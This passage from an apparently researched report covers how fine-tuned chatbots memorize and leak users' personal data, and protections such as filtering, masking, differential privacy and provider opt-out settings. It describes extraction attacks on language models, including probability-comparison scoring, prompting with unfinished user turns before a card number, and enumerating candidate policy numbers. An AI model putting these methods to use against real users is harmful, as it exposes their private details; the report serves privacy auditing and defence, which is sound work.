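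Common answers are a problem for such an attack, because a model may give a large city a high probability for anyone. The researchers therefore compare two probabilities for each candidate:

score = log p(candidate | description of the person) − log p(candidate | general phrase)

Suppose the model gives London a probability of 0.20 after a description of the person and 0.18 after a general phrase such as "The city is". London's score is then about 0.1. If a small town's probability rises from 0.001 after the general phrase to 0.05 after the description, its score is about 3.9, which suggests the model has linked the town to that person. Measuring leakage against the original model's rate is similar, since both comparisons remove what the model would have guessed anyway.

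Furukawa and Oprea found that even limited knowledge about a person can substantially increase the attacker's success. This shows that models can leak personal data from conversations even when the loss is computed only on replies. It would be evidence against masking user turns only if the personal details appeared solely in those turns. The scenario assumes a chatbot that remembers and reuses what users have said, so some replies may also have contained the details.

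In *A Study on the Extraction of Training Dataset from Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Vavekanand, Ruzimbaevich and Jumaniyozova (2025) invented 1,000 customers and wrote a short chat about each. The user's message gave the customer's name and credit card number and asked for a product, and the reply named only the product. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open-weight chat model, computing loss on the whole chat in some experiments and on the reply alone in others.

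Their simpler attack gives the model an unfinished user turn that stops just before the card number. Like Barbero and colleagues' attack, it requires control over the turn markers. Vavekanand and colleagues report that extraction was relatively straightforward with direct access to the model, especially when the loss covered the whole chat. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' findings, and the text at risk here is a private number. However, the standard setup trained the model for 20 passes over a small set of nearly identical chats, which made memorization unusually likely.

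Vavekanand and colleagues expected that attack to fail with response-only loss, so they designed another that works backward from the reply. The attacker inserts different possible card numbers into the user's message and measures the probability the model assigns to the known reply each time. If training has linked the real number to that reply, the real number should make the reply more probable than the others do. The researchers report that comparing these probabilities can reveal something about the training data, but the real number did not always produce the highest probability.

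This attack works because masking doesn't remove the link from number to reply, which the previous section described in Priya's chat. But the attacker must know the rest of the chat, including the exact reply, and have access to token probabilities. A 16-digit card number has far too many possible values to test one by one, so the attack could at most confirm a number from a short list. Priya's policy number has only four digits, so an attacker could try all 10,000 possible values.

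## How personal details leak through the model's replies

Response-only loss still trains the model to write any personal details that its replies repeat. How much the model memorizes from such a reply depends largely on whether the detail is still in the input. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that models barely memorized codes they could copy from the user's message, but readily memorized codes that were no longer in it.

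### What replies repeat

Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2023), in *Are Chatbots Ready for Privacy-Sensitive Applications?*, asked ChatGPT to summarize the cover letters of 100 job candidates. It kept personal data word for word in 57.4% of cases. Cover letters are full of personal data, so this figure is a poor guide to chats in general, but many other tasks also require the reply to repeat such data. Furukawa and Oprea give as examples editing an email to a doctor, answering a question about someone's insurance, and drafting a court filing, which needs the user's name, date of birth, address and social security number.

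Priya, who asked whether her insurance covers a burst pipe, could receive replies that use her details in three ways.

| Priya's message in the training data | The model's reply | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| "My policy number is 4827" | "Policy 4827 covers burst pipes" | Copy the number |
| "I was born on 9 June 1961" | "At 65, you may get a discount" | Work out her age |
| "My policy number is [redacted]" | "Policy 4827 covers burst pipes" | Recall the number |

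A training example can lack a detail that the original chat contained. The company may have removed it from the user's message but not from the reply, or dropped an attachment or an earlier turn. Or the chatbot may have taken the number from its stored notes about Priya, which the company left out of the training data.

### Details the model can copy

In October 2026, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested all three situations with canaries. They fine-tuned open-weight models, computing the loss only on the replies. Every canary's reply contained an invented code, while its input contained the same code, an encoded version, or a redaction in its place. After training, the researchers masked the code in the input and measured its exposure, which is higher when the model ranks the true code closer to the top. They also checked whether the model wrote the code out.

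In one task, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B learned to label the topics of bank customers' questions from the Banking77 dataset, and its accuracy rose from 56.1% to 93.1%. The researchers included 64 canaries, questions to which they had added an invented customer name and a four-digit request reference that the reply had to include. In another task, a model had to read a code such as PRJ-TQW7-2KMP from a screenshot and type it into a search field. The table gives median exposure with the code hidden at test time.

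| Task and model | Code visible in training | Code redacted in training | Maximum exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank questions, GPT-OSS-20B | 1.18 after 64 appearances | Maximum by 16 appearances | 13.29 |
| Questions about financial tables, Qwen3-14B | 0.87 after 512 appearances | Maximum by 32 appearances | 13.29 |
| Screenshots, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.39 after 128 appearances | Maximum by 4 appearances | 14.29 |

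The scores for visible codes are close to those of models never trained on the canaries, which scored 0.98 on the bank questions and 1.10 on the screenshots, even though the codes appeared very often in training. At 128 appearances each, the canaries made up 46% of the screenshot model's training examples.

To confirm that the models were copying, the researchers put a different code in the input. GPT-OSS-20B wrote the new code every time. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which read screenshots, did so 91.2% of the time and never gave the original code.

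Training on a reply that repeats a policy number leaves little trace of the number if it also appears in the user's message, because the model can already predict it by copying. If Priya's message contains 4827 and the model gives each digit in the reply a probability of 0.99, the number adds only 0.04 to the loss. If the company has redacted the number from her message but not from the reply, and each digit has a probability of 0.1, it adds 9.2. Training adjusts the model less for a token as its probability approaches 1, so a number the model can copy has little effect. The model may get better at copying policy numbers, but it doesn't need to store any of them to do so.

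An experiment on teaching models new facts supports this explanation. In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) fine-tuned models on questions and answers about invented news items. The models learned much of the news when the questions stood alone. When a short conversation stating the news came before each question, they learned almost nothing, and this held across model sizes. Park and colleagues suggest that models learn little from an answer when the context already supplies the fact.

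Copying also weakens the previous section's suggestion that restated math problems explain the leakage that remained after masking. The model can copy a restated problem from the user turn, so it should learn little from the restatement.

### When a visible detail still leaks

A model can memorize a detail even when the detail is shown in its input during training. *Extracting Training Data from Document-Based VQA Models* (Pinto, Rauschmayr and colleagues, 2024) studied models that answer questions about images of documents. The answer was printed on the page during training, and the researchers then blanked it out and asked the training question again.

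Researchers tested 4,654 answers on Donut, one of three models in the study. For 63 of them, Donut still gave the correct answer while a version that had not trained on those examples failed. Some of these answers were personal data that occurred only once in the training set. When the researchers trained Donut on images at the lowest resolution, the number of recovered answers rose to 756. This fits the copying explanation, since a model is more likely to memorize an answer it can't read. But the 63 answers at full resolution show that Donut can memorize some answers even when the text is legible.

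The main attack required the rest of the document and the exact training question. A simple change to training cut the number of recoveries from 63 to 2. Pinto and colleagues added copies of the documents with the answers removed and trained Donut to respond that the answer was not present.

Furukawa and Oprea's medical and legal chats are closer to the conversations a chatbot has with its users. The researchers made sure that the replies contained personal data, and in some tasks, such as editing a draft email, the user's message did too. An attacker who knew only a patient's name could find the patient's email address within 50 guesses in 15.9% of attempts, up from 7.9% before fine-tuning. For dates of birth, the rate was 0.2%.

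The difference matters because fine-tuning may only have taught the model the usual format of the email addresses, whereas a birth date can hardly be guessed from a name. Given the person's whole chat except the personal data, the attacker found the date in 2.6% of attempts, up from zero, which is some evidence of memorization. These figures combine all the tasks, so they can't show how much of the leakage came from details the model could have copied.

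### Details the model transforms

Schwarzschild and colleagues used codes in encoded form to study replies that change what the user wrote. In an email-rewriting task, the input showed the code 2893 either in binary, as 00101101001101, or as "cherry apple kiwi cherry". The fruit version keeps the first digit, then adds each later digit to the original digit before it and keeps only the last digit of the sum, so 2893 becomes 2072. Each digit from 0 to 9 is then replaced with a fruit.

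Both encodings led to more memorization than a visible code and less than a redacted one. After 64 appearances, the models trained on redacted codes wrote out all 64 codes when tested with the code hidden. The models trained on encoded codes wrote out none, but ranked the true codes higher than expected by chance.

Exposure was higher when the transformation was harder. In a version of the screenshot task with four appearances per canary, reversing blocks of characters gave a median exposure of at most 1.9. Shifting every letter and digit by four places gave 3.05. Doing both raised exposure to as much as 8.76, compared with 14.29 for redacted codes.

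The models had mostly failed to learn how to decode. After 64 appearances, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B gave the correct code for all 64 binary strings from their training data, but for none of 256 new ones. They had linked particular strings to particular codes, so their success on familiar strings was also a form of memorization.

Real replies usually involve easier transformations. A current chatbot can work out an age from a birth date or reformat a phone number, so training on such replies may leave about as little trace as copying. Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest that a model's existing ability to perform a transformation might reduce memorization, but leave this for future work. A reply that infers a pregnancy from several vague symptoms is harder to predict from the user's message. Training on it might have an effect closer to that of training on an encoded code, though the experiments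 included no such inferences.

### Details the input no longer shows

When the input lacks a detail, the model can predict it only by linking it to something that remains, such as the customer's name. GPT-OSS-20B's median exposure for redacted codes rose from 3.95 after four appearances to 8.90 after eight, and reached the maximum after 16. The risk for a chat used only once is lower. In the screenshot task, none of the four models wrote out a redacted code after one or two appearances, although some already ranked the true code first.

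Other researchers deliberately remove information from a model's input to make the model store it. In *Adaptive-Policy Distillation*, Cho, Jeon and Choo (2026) gave a model a list of 64 random codes and had it answer questions about them. They then trained a copy of the model to match those answers without the list in its input. With eight-digit codes, two of the four training methods reached their highest accuracy within 100 steps.

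A company could create the same conditions by accident if it removes 4827 from Priya's message but not from the reply. Training then rewards the model for producing the number from her name and the rest of the chat. If the number stays in both, the model can copy it from her message, and if it is removed from both, the model has no number to learn. Scrubbing only the user's message may therefore increase memorization compared with leaving both alone. This is an inference from the canary results, because Schwarzschild and colleagues redacted invented codes and did not test a scrubbing tool on real chats.

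Such a mismatch could arise if a company cleans only users' messages because it sees them as the source of personal data. A tool that checks every turn could also catch a detail in one place and miss it in another. When Furukawa and Oprea tested Microsoft Presidio, an open-source scrubbing tool, it left nearly half of the location mentions unmasked. The name of a small town could therefore be removed from the question but stay in the answer.

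A company can find these cases by comparing each scrubbed reply with the remaining input and flagging any name or number that appears only in the reply. The earlier check, which looks for details in both the user turn and the reply, would miss them. Some flagged items will be harmless facts that the model supplied, so the company also needs to compare the reply with the original chat. If a detail is personal, removing it from the reply is safer than restoring it to the input, because Donut leaked some answers that it could read during training.

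### Timing and other examples

How well a model memorizes a code depends on more than how many times the code appears. Schwarzschild and colleagues inserted each redacted Banking77 canary eight times, in the first, middle or last fifth of training. They used two schedules for the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the parameters. Under cosine decay, the learning rate falls almost to zero by the end of training.

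| Learning rate | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.68 | 8.74 | 13.29 |
| Cosine decay | 8.76 | 8.16 | 1.32 |

With a constant learning rate, the model had less time to forget the late canaries. With cosine decay, the last updates were probably too small for the model to learn much about them. The two schedules also had different peak rates, so the decay may not explain the whole difference. Even so, an auditor who planted canaries only at the end of a run with cosine decay could badly underestimate the risk to chats from early in the run.

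Other canaries in the training data also affect the result. Redacted Banking77 codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when every canary appeared four times. They reached the maximum of 13.29 when other canaries in the same run appeared 16, 32 or 64 times. The second design had 1,856 canary examples instead of 256, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

In a test on emails, researchers changed only the order of the training examples. They measured 64 canaries near the end of training and placed another 64 either shortly before or shortly after them. Moving the second group from after to before raised exposure for 86% of the measured canaries, by a median of 4.77 bits. The cause is unknown. Familiarity with the format might explain the increase, although in a single follow-up run, 512 different canaries that appeared once each did not have the same effect.

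The order effect makes it harder to estimate the risk for real chats. Heavily repeated canaries could make rare details seem more vulnerable than they are. But if a company's data contains many repeated details in a similar format, such as policy numbers, a test with only a few rare canaries could underestimate the risk.

### How far the canary results apply

All the secrets in the OpenAI experiments were invented codes in a fixed format, and each canary appeared in the same context each time. The results may not apply to an illness that a user mentions in dozens of chats, in different words each time. For redacted codes, the email and financial-table prompts also included an instruction to put the missing code in the reply. A scrubbed customer chat would contain no such instruction.

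Schwarzschild and colleagues always masked user turns out of the loss, so their results don't show how much protection masking adds. The low exposure of visible codes may depend on the mask, because without it the model would also be trained to predict the code where the user first writes it, before there is anything to copy.

The tests also used a fixed set of prompts and always took the model's most likely next token. The researchers acknowledge that adversarial prompts might extract more.

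The researchers work for OpenAI, which trains on users' chats and would benefit from evidence that ordinary replies cause little memorization. But they warn against treating low exposure as a general privacy guarantee. Their models are publicly available, and they plan to release the synthetic data, so other researchers should be able to repeat much of the work.

### A canary test for replies

A company can adapt the method to its own training process. The steps below build on Schwarzschild and colleagues' advice to auditors.

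1. Write canary chats that resemble the company's real ones, each with an invented person and a random secret in the reply. Show the secret in some user turns, change its form in others and redact it in the rest. Keep some canaries out of training to measure what the model would guess anyway.
2. Add the canaries in place of ordinary examples, so that the amount of training stays the same. Vary the number of appearances, starting from one, and place the canaries early, in the middle and late. Use the learning-rate schedule of the real training run. Test rare canaries both alone and alongside heavily repeated ones.
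3. After training, query the model with the secret visible, hidden and replaced by a new one, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged.
4. Report exposure and exact recovery separately, with the number of candidates, the prompts, and the results for the canaries kept out of training.

The three queries in step 3 help to distinguish copying from memorization.

| Secret in the test prompt | A model that only copies | A model that has memorized the secret |
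|---|---|---|
| Visible | Writes the secret | Writes the secret |
| Hidden | Can only guess | Ranks the secret highly or writes it |
| Replaced | Writes the new secret | May still write the original |

A model can answer correctly by reading a visible secret, so a correct answer alone doesn't show that it memorized the secret. Replacing the secret with a different one is more informative. Screenshot models that had trained on binary codes 128 times often wrote the original code even when the researchers displayed a different one.

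To measure how much masking user turns helps, a company also needs to repeat the test with those turns counted in the loss. It should try adversarial prompts as well, since the OpenAI team did not.

Measuring only exact recovery can miss a large amount of memorization. After 16 appearances with redacted codes, Qwen2.5-VL-32B ranked the true code first among 20,000 candidates in 199 of 216 tests but wrote it out in only 73. After 32 appearances, it ranked every true code first and wrote out nearly all of them.

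## Filtering, differential privacy and other protections

Masking user turns doesn't protect personal details in replies, and the mask can fail, so a company that trains on chats needs other protections too. A team would normally clean the text first, then limit what the model can learn from the rest. Differential privacy is the only one of these protections with a mathematical guarantee, but a guarantee that covers only single conversations gives little protection to a user who has hundreds.

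### Filters and their error rates

OpenAI's Privacy Filter has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only about 50 million of them for each token, so it can run on a laptop. According to *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI took a small model trained to predict text and replaced its output layer so that it labels tokens instead of predicting them. Each of its eight layers combines information from up to 128 tokens on either side. The filter calculates 33 scores for every token, one for ordinary text and four for each of eight categories of personal data. The four scores are for the token beginning, continuing, ending or making up the whole of an item. A final step picks the most plausible sequence of labels. A company can adjust this step so that the filter catches more personal data, but it will then also remove more harmless text.

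In the table, recall is the share of personal-data tokens that the filter flagged, and precision is the share of flagged tokens that were personal data.

| Test text | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic general text in six languages | 98.1% | 96.8% |
| Passwords and keys in computer code | 96.5% | 75.0% |
| Synthetic medical and legal questions | 79.5% | 41.4% |
| Short English texts that name the type of data first | 86.3% | 95.1% |
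| The same, but naming the type afterward | 70.5% | 86.9% |
| The same, with no clue to the type | 58.4% | 81.6% |

The low precision on medical and legal questions is partly due to the test, which counts only the writer's own details as personal data and so records an error when the filter removes a relative's name. The low recall is more worrying. The filter found 32% of phone numbers and 21% of addresses when the text gave no clue to what they were, and people often paste both into a chat without explanation.

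In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) independently tested the filter on 32 data sets. Recall was 70% to 85% on most collections of personal data but 49% on English financial text, where the filter missed details in prose, such as employers' names. Uppala counted an item only if the filter marked its exact start and end, which is stricter than counting tokens. The filter did better than Microsoft Presidio, the older scrubbing tool mentioned in the previous section, on every collection of personal data where Uppala compared them.

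The two evaluations' results seem to conflict for other scripts. De Bourcy and colleagues report a recall of 86% for Arabic and 89% for Russian, while Uppala's F1 scores for names in Farsi and Ukrainian are close to zero. Uppala took those names from encyclopedic text, so many presumably belong to public figures, whom OpenAI designed the filter to ignore. This may lower the scores, but English names from the same collection scored 0.40, so the filter is probably weaker in those scripts.

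Even a small miss rate leaves a lot of personal data in a large collection. Suppose a million chats contain 500,000 items the filter is designed to find, and that it finds items at the same rate as tokens. At a recall of 98.1%, it leaves 9,500 of them in the training data. At 79.5%, it leaves 102,500, and at 58.4%, 208,000. De Bourcy and colleagues warn that the filter is more likely to miss uncommon names and regional naming conventions, so it may remove one person's name from nearly all their chats but leave another's in most of theirs.

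A company can reduce the errors by training the filter on the kind of text it handles. Training on a tenth of the available medical and legal examples raised the filter's recall on that test from 79.5% to 96.0%. Uppala found that XLM-RoBERTa, an older model, needed only about 500 labelled examples to outperform the filter without extra training on one English collection. But someone has to read real chats to label them.

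As earlier sections explained, even a perfect filter of this kind would leave in details of an illness or a family quarrel, and filtering the user's message but not the reply can make memorization worse.

### Repeated text and Randomized Masked Fine-Tuning

The more often a passage appears in the training data, the more likely a model is to reproduce it. Removing duplicate passages therefore reduces memorization. Earlier research summarized in *Randomized Masked Finetuning* (Joshi and Smith, 2025) found that it can also improve the model. But standard tools look for long repeated passages, so they miss an email address that appears in hundreds of otherwise different messages. In the 10,000 Enron emails that Joshi and Smith used, one address appeared 879 times.

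Their method, Randomized Masked Fine-Tuning, targets such repeats. Software keeps the first occurrence of each email address and replaces every later one with an invented lookalike. Each lookalike keeps one part of the original (the first name, surname or domain), and the software draws the other two at random, so joan.harlow@example.com might become joan.price@example.org. Despite its name, the method doesn't mask any loss. The model can still learn what an email address looks like, but each real address appears only once in the data.

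Joshi and Smith fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the emails for three passes, then prompted it with 16,000 snippets of web text. They compared their method with a form of deduplication that removed email headers containing repeated addresses. The table shows averages over training. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts text, in this case emails it hadn't trained on.

| Training data | Share of real addresses produced | Increase in perplexity |
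|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.308% | – |
| Headers with repeated addresses removed | 0.084% | 23.9% |
| Repeated addresses replaced | 0.049% | 5.7% |

The data contained 24,480 different addresses, so these rates correspond to about 75, 21 and 12 addresses. The perplexity comparison probably favors replacement, because the test emails presumably still had the headers that deduplication removed from the training data. On encyclopedia and web text, the model trained on deduplicated data had the lower perplexity.

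Random web snippets are a weak attack. Someone who knew the words before an address might recover more, but Joshi and Smith didn't test this. The method doesn't protect an address that appears only once, and an invented address may belong to a real person. It also relies on the fixed format of email addresses, so it wouldn't work for something like an illness.

### Taking private details out of the loss

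A company can also leave private details in the text but exclude them from the training loss, in both user turns and replies. *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (2025) does this with a prepared list of identifying words, which the model can use as context but is not trained to predict. *Leverage Unlearning to Sanitize LLMs* (2025) describes a stricter variant that replaces each identifying word with a padding token, which the loss ignores. Both methods cover only the details that a person or a filter has already found.

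Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Surprise Masking*, avoid the need for a list. They use a public reference model that has not trained on the private data, and exclude from the loss any passage that this model predicts poorly. The score for a window of n tokens is their average loss:

surprise = −(1/n) Σ log p_reference(token | all earlier tokens)

If the reference model gives each digit of 4827 in Priya's message about her insurance a probability of 0.1, the average loss for those four tokens is 2.3. If it gives the four words "Does it cover a" probabilities of 0.3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.5, their average loss is 0.9. With a threshold of 2, the software would exclude the number and keep the words. The version for private values in code also excludes exact repeats of a selected passage, which would otherwise have a low loss because the reference model can copy them.

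The researchers, who work at OpenAI, tested this on synthetic chats about programming. In 10,000 of the chats, the reply contained one of 100 private values, such as a username or a recovery code, so each value appeared 100 times. After fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B, they gave it roughly the first three-quarters of each value and 128 attempts to complete it. The completions were close enough to count as a recovery for 66.3% of the values after ordinary training, and for 2.3% with the strongest setting of Surprise Masking. Excluding the same number of tokens at random didn't help. Privacy Filter did little to reduce extraction in this test, even though its categories include usernames and passwords.

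Surprise Masking also made the model much less likely to reproduce users' coding habits, which filters don't look for. The researchers gave each of ten invented users a habit, such as using unnecessary parentheses. The model showed the relevant habit in 23.6% of test tasks after ordinary training and in 1.3% after Surprise Masking. Surprise Masking preserved performance on the programming tasks in both experiments.

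Surprise Masking suits code, where private values stand out from the predictable text around them, better than ordinary prose. Tyagi and colleagues measured how often a private passage would score higher than a harmless one, where 50% is no better than chance. The rate was 88% for private values in code, 66% for a broad collection of personal data, and 57% for transcripts containing clues to a person's identity. A company that used the method on general chats would therefore have to exclude a lot of useful text from the training loss or leave many private details in it. The researchers recommend testing the score on labelled examples before training, and choosing another method if it doesn't separate private text from harmless text well.

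### How differential privacy works

Because differential privacy limits the effect of every record, whatever it contains, nobody has to find the private details first. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, give the standard definition. Take any two data sets D and D′ that differ by one record. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set of possible results O:

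Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one record can raise the probability of any result, and a smaller value gives more privacy. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceeding this limit, and developers usually set it far below one in a million.

Suppose an attacker has one guess at Priya's policy number, which is random and appears in a single record. If the company leaves out that record, the chance of guessing right is 1 in 10,000. If it includes the record, the chance is at most e^ε in 10,000, plus δ. That is about 7 in 10,000 when ε is 2, but almost 30% when ε is 8. These are upper limits, and an actual attack may succeed far less often.

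To achieve this, the training software changes how it updates the model. It first calculates a separate gradient g for each record and shortens any gradient longer than a chosen limit C, a step called clipping:

clipped g = g · min(1, C / ‖g‖)

If the clipping limit C is 1, the software multiplies a gradient of length 5 by 0.2. It then sums the clipped gradients in the batch and adds random noise to the total for each parameter. The standard deviation of the noise is σC, where σ is the noise multiplier. Clipping limits how much one record can contribute, and the noise hides whether it contributed. Each update adds to the privacy loss, so the developer tracks the total, ε.

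Google trained VaultGemma, an open-weight model with a billion parameters, using a noise multiplier of about 0.61 and an average of 518,000 text sequences per update, with a final ε of 2 (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, *VaultGemma*, 2025). The noise is large enough to hide one clipped gradient but small compared with the sum of hundreds of thousands of gradients that share a direction. When the researchers prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples, they detected no memorization, whereas every earlier Gemma model had shown some.

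### One conversation, one user, or many users

Differential privacy protects individual records, and the developer decides what counts as a record. For VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long chat could fill several sequences, and if the same sequence appears twice in the training data, each copy counts as a separate record.

If a private fact appears in k records, the protection weakens. Under a rule called group privacy, ε grows to kε, and δ grows to as much as k · e^((k−1)ε) · δ. If a user has 500 conversations that all mention the same illness, and the company guarantees an ε of 2 per conversation, the user's ε is 1,000. Above an ε of 9.2, the guarantee no longer limits an attacker's chance of guessing a four-digit number, and above about 37 it no longer limits the chance of guessing a 16-digit card number, so a guarantee with an ε of 1,000 has no practical value.

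Group privacy describes the worst case, so the illness won't necessarily leak. But the company can't claim an ε of 2 for that user. To guarantee an ε of 2 across all 500 conversations by this rule, it would need an ε of 0.004 for each one. A per-conversation guarantee protects heavy users least, and *Mind the Privacy Unit!* (2024) concludes that equal protection requires treating each user as the unit.

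Under a per-user guarantee, D and D′ differ by everything one person contributed, so ε covers all 500 conversations together. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, recommend this unit of protection or a larger one whenever possible. In practice, a company can apply the guarantee only to each account, so someone with two accounts has twice the stated ε.

Many users can also reveal the same fact about one person. Ponomareva and colleagues give the example of several relatives who each discuss a family member's medical condition. The table shows the limit on ε for such a fact.

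| Where the fact appears | Guarantee of 2 per conversation | Guarantee of 2 per user |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 2 | 2 |
| 500 conversations by one user | 1,000 | 2 |
| One conversation by each of 5 relatives | 10 | 10 |
| 20 conversations by each of 5 relatives | 200 | 10 |
| One conversation by each of 200 patients of the same doctor | 400 | 400 |

A per-user guarantee still gives the family some protection, though much less than the stated ε suggests. Neither guarantee protects the doctor, who may not even use the chatbot and so may have no account to protect.

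Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025), in *It's My Data Too*, propose assigning each training example to everyone it concerns. In their main example, email, a message in which Alice hopes that Bob is recovering well from surgery belongs to both Alice, who sent it, and Bob, who received it. The company then selects messages so that no person is assigned more than a fixed number of them. Finding the largest such selection is computationally hard, so the researchers add messages one by one as long as nobody exceeds the limit. This method tends to keep messages that involve fewer people. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (2025) offers a way to spread the selection over many computers.

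Emails list their senders and recipients, but a chat log identifies only the account holder. To apply this method to Lena's chat about a patient's complaint, the company would have to recognize Joan, Marek and the former husband, then match them to mentions of them in other users' chats. This would create an index of people who never used the product, which is itself a privacy risk.

### What differential privacy costs

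Most research on differential privacy is about protecting single examples, as Ganesh and Charles (2025) note in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*. Protecting a whole user is harder because the noise has to hide all of that user's conversations. A company can limit each user to a fixed number of conversations and sample from the resulting pool, or it can sample users and combine the gradients from each user's conversations before clipping. Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* and found that sampling users worked significantly better when the privacy guarantee had to be strong or plenty of computing power was available.

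Limiting each user's contributions discards data. If every user had 461 conversations, like the average donor in Karnam and colleagues' study, and the company kept ten per user, it would train on about 2% of its chats. The company also needs enough users, because private fine-tuning of a language model typically requires at least tens of thousands of protected units (in this case, users), according to Ponomareva and colleagues. A popular chatbot has that many users, but a hospital's own chatbot may not. Private training also needs larger batches and more trial runs, and calculating a separate gradient for each record is slow. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) treats the number of people in the data as a budget, alongside computing power and ε.

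The loss of quality from differential privacy varies widely. VaultGemma performs about as well as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. On a trivia test, it scored 11.2, while Gemma 3, a non-private model of about the same size, scored 39.8. Developers can avoid much of this loss by training a model normally on other text and using differential privacy only when fine-tuning it on chats, but this leaves the other text unprotected.

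Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung applied differential privacy to reinforcement learning, protecting each prompt together with all the model's answers to it. With an ε of 8, their 1.5-billion-parameter model improved 85% and 90% as much as it did with ordinary training on two sets of math problems, but only 45% as much on a test of common sense. The guarantee covers a single prompt, so it would give no meaningful protection to a user with hundreds of prompts.

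A model trained with differential privacy may also state more falsehoods. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles and asked it to write articles on some of the same topics. They measured the share of the model's claims that the real articles supported.

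| Training | AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Private, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Private, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Private fine-tuning removed most of the gain in accuracy, and all of it on AI topics with an ε of 8. This is partly the intended effect, since a method that hides single records also prevents the model from learning a fact that appears in only one. In further experiments, a fact had to recur several times before the private model learned it. But when the model hadn't learned a fact, it invented something instead of leaving the fact out. A company that wants a model to learn from chats how people phrase requests, and not facts about the world, might lose less, but Ramesh and colleagues didn't test that.

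### Training on something other than the chats

A company can also use differential privacy to produce synthetic substitutes for users' prompts. It fine-tunes a model on real prompts with differential privacy, has that model write new prompts, and trains the chatbot on them in the ordinary way. The privacy guarantee holds whatever the company does with the fine-tuned model and its output, as long as it doesn't return to the original data. The company can therefore generate as many prompts as it likes, let staff read them, and reuse them for later models. Without differential privacy, synthetic prompts carry the same risk of copying users' messages as the user simulators described earlier.

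The choice of unit matters here as much as in direct training. If the guarantee covers only single conversations, the model that writes the prompts could still learn an illness that one user mentions in hundreds of conversations. Ponomareva and colleagues add that useful synthetic data is generally harder to produce than one privately trained model, because the data has to serve purposes nobody has planned yet. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung point out that synthetic prompts also lack checked answers, so they cannot be used for some reinforcement learning.

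A company can avoid private data altogether by paying people to write prompts or having a model generate them. These prompts reveal nothing about the product's users, but they may not resemble what users type. Ponomareva and colleagues expect people paid to talk to an assistant to be more articulate and more guarded than real users.

Some improvements don't require training on chats at all. To find out whether replies are too long, the company could count the users who complain about length, then write its own examples of shorter letters. If each user adds at most 1 to the count, a small amount of noise makes the published total differentially private. For an ε below 1, Ponomareva and colleagues give the formula:

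standard deviation of the noise = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

With an ε of 0.5 and a δ of one in a million, the noise has a standard deviation of about 10.6. On a count of 40,000 users, an error of that size makes no practical difference, and the guarantee covers everything each user wrote. Training needs far more noise because it releases millions of numbers over thousands of updates. But a count covers only what someone has thought to measure, and it can't teach a model the many ways people express a complaint. Software or staff must still process the private chats to produce the count.

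### What providers say they use

For consumer chats, the documented protections are mostly filtering and separating the text from the account. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they do this before training (see the first section), but neither description includes an error rate. De Bourcy and colleagues list preparing training data as one use of Privacy Filter and say OpenAI has an internal version that distinguishes private from public information. They don't say whether OpenAI uses either version on ChatGPT conversations.

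Google has published much of the research on differential privacy described here. Google Research's *Protecting users with differentially private synthetic training data* reports that the company uses private synthetic data for several applications, including classifying safe content. The VaultGemma report lists web documents, code and scientific articles as the model's training data. Neither document mentions using differential privacy to train on Gemini users' chats. Providers may use protections they haven't described, so a customer who wants to rely on differential privacy should ask for the ε, the δ and the unit they cover.

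## Provider defaults and opt-out settings

Most large chatbot companies train on consumers' conversations unless the user changes a setting. They generally leave business customers' chats out of training unless the customer agrees. Even after a consumer opts out, rating a reply can let the company use the whole conversation for training, and a safety flag can also make a chat available for training.

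### What each provider does

The table compares eight providers. The entries for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft come mainly from the companies' help pages as they stood between July and December 2026. The other entries are older, and the policies they describe may have changed. The xAI and DeepSeek rows follow *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026), a comparison of five chatbots as of February 23, 2026. The Amazon row follows *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study of policies from May 2025. The Meta row combines that study with company statements and news reports from 2023 to March 2026.

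The newer rows also contain two kinds of older entry. The entry for Anthropic's preset comes from Christakis, and the entries on how Anthropic and Google treat minors come from King and colleagues. A dash marks a missing entry.

| Provider | Default for consumers | Where to refuse | Business and API | Retention with training on or off | Human review | Minors | Date checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
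| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | On | Settings > Data controls > "Improve the model for everyone" | Off unless the organization opts in | Same for both: until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | For abuse, support and legal matters, and for training if it is on | A parent can manage the setting on a linked teen account | Aug–Dec 2026 |
| Anthropic (Claude) | On | Settings > Privacy > "Help Improve Claude" | Consumer training rules don't apply | On: up to 5 years. Off: up to 30 days after the user deletes the chat | Possible, including after a safety flag | No users under 18 | Jul–Aug 2026 |
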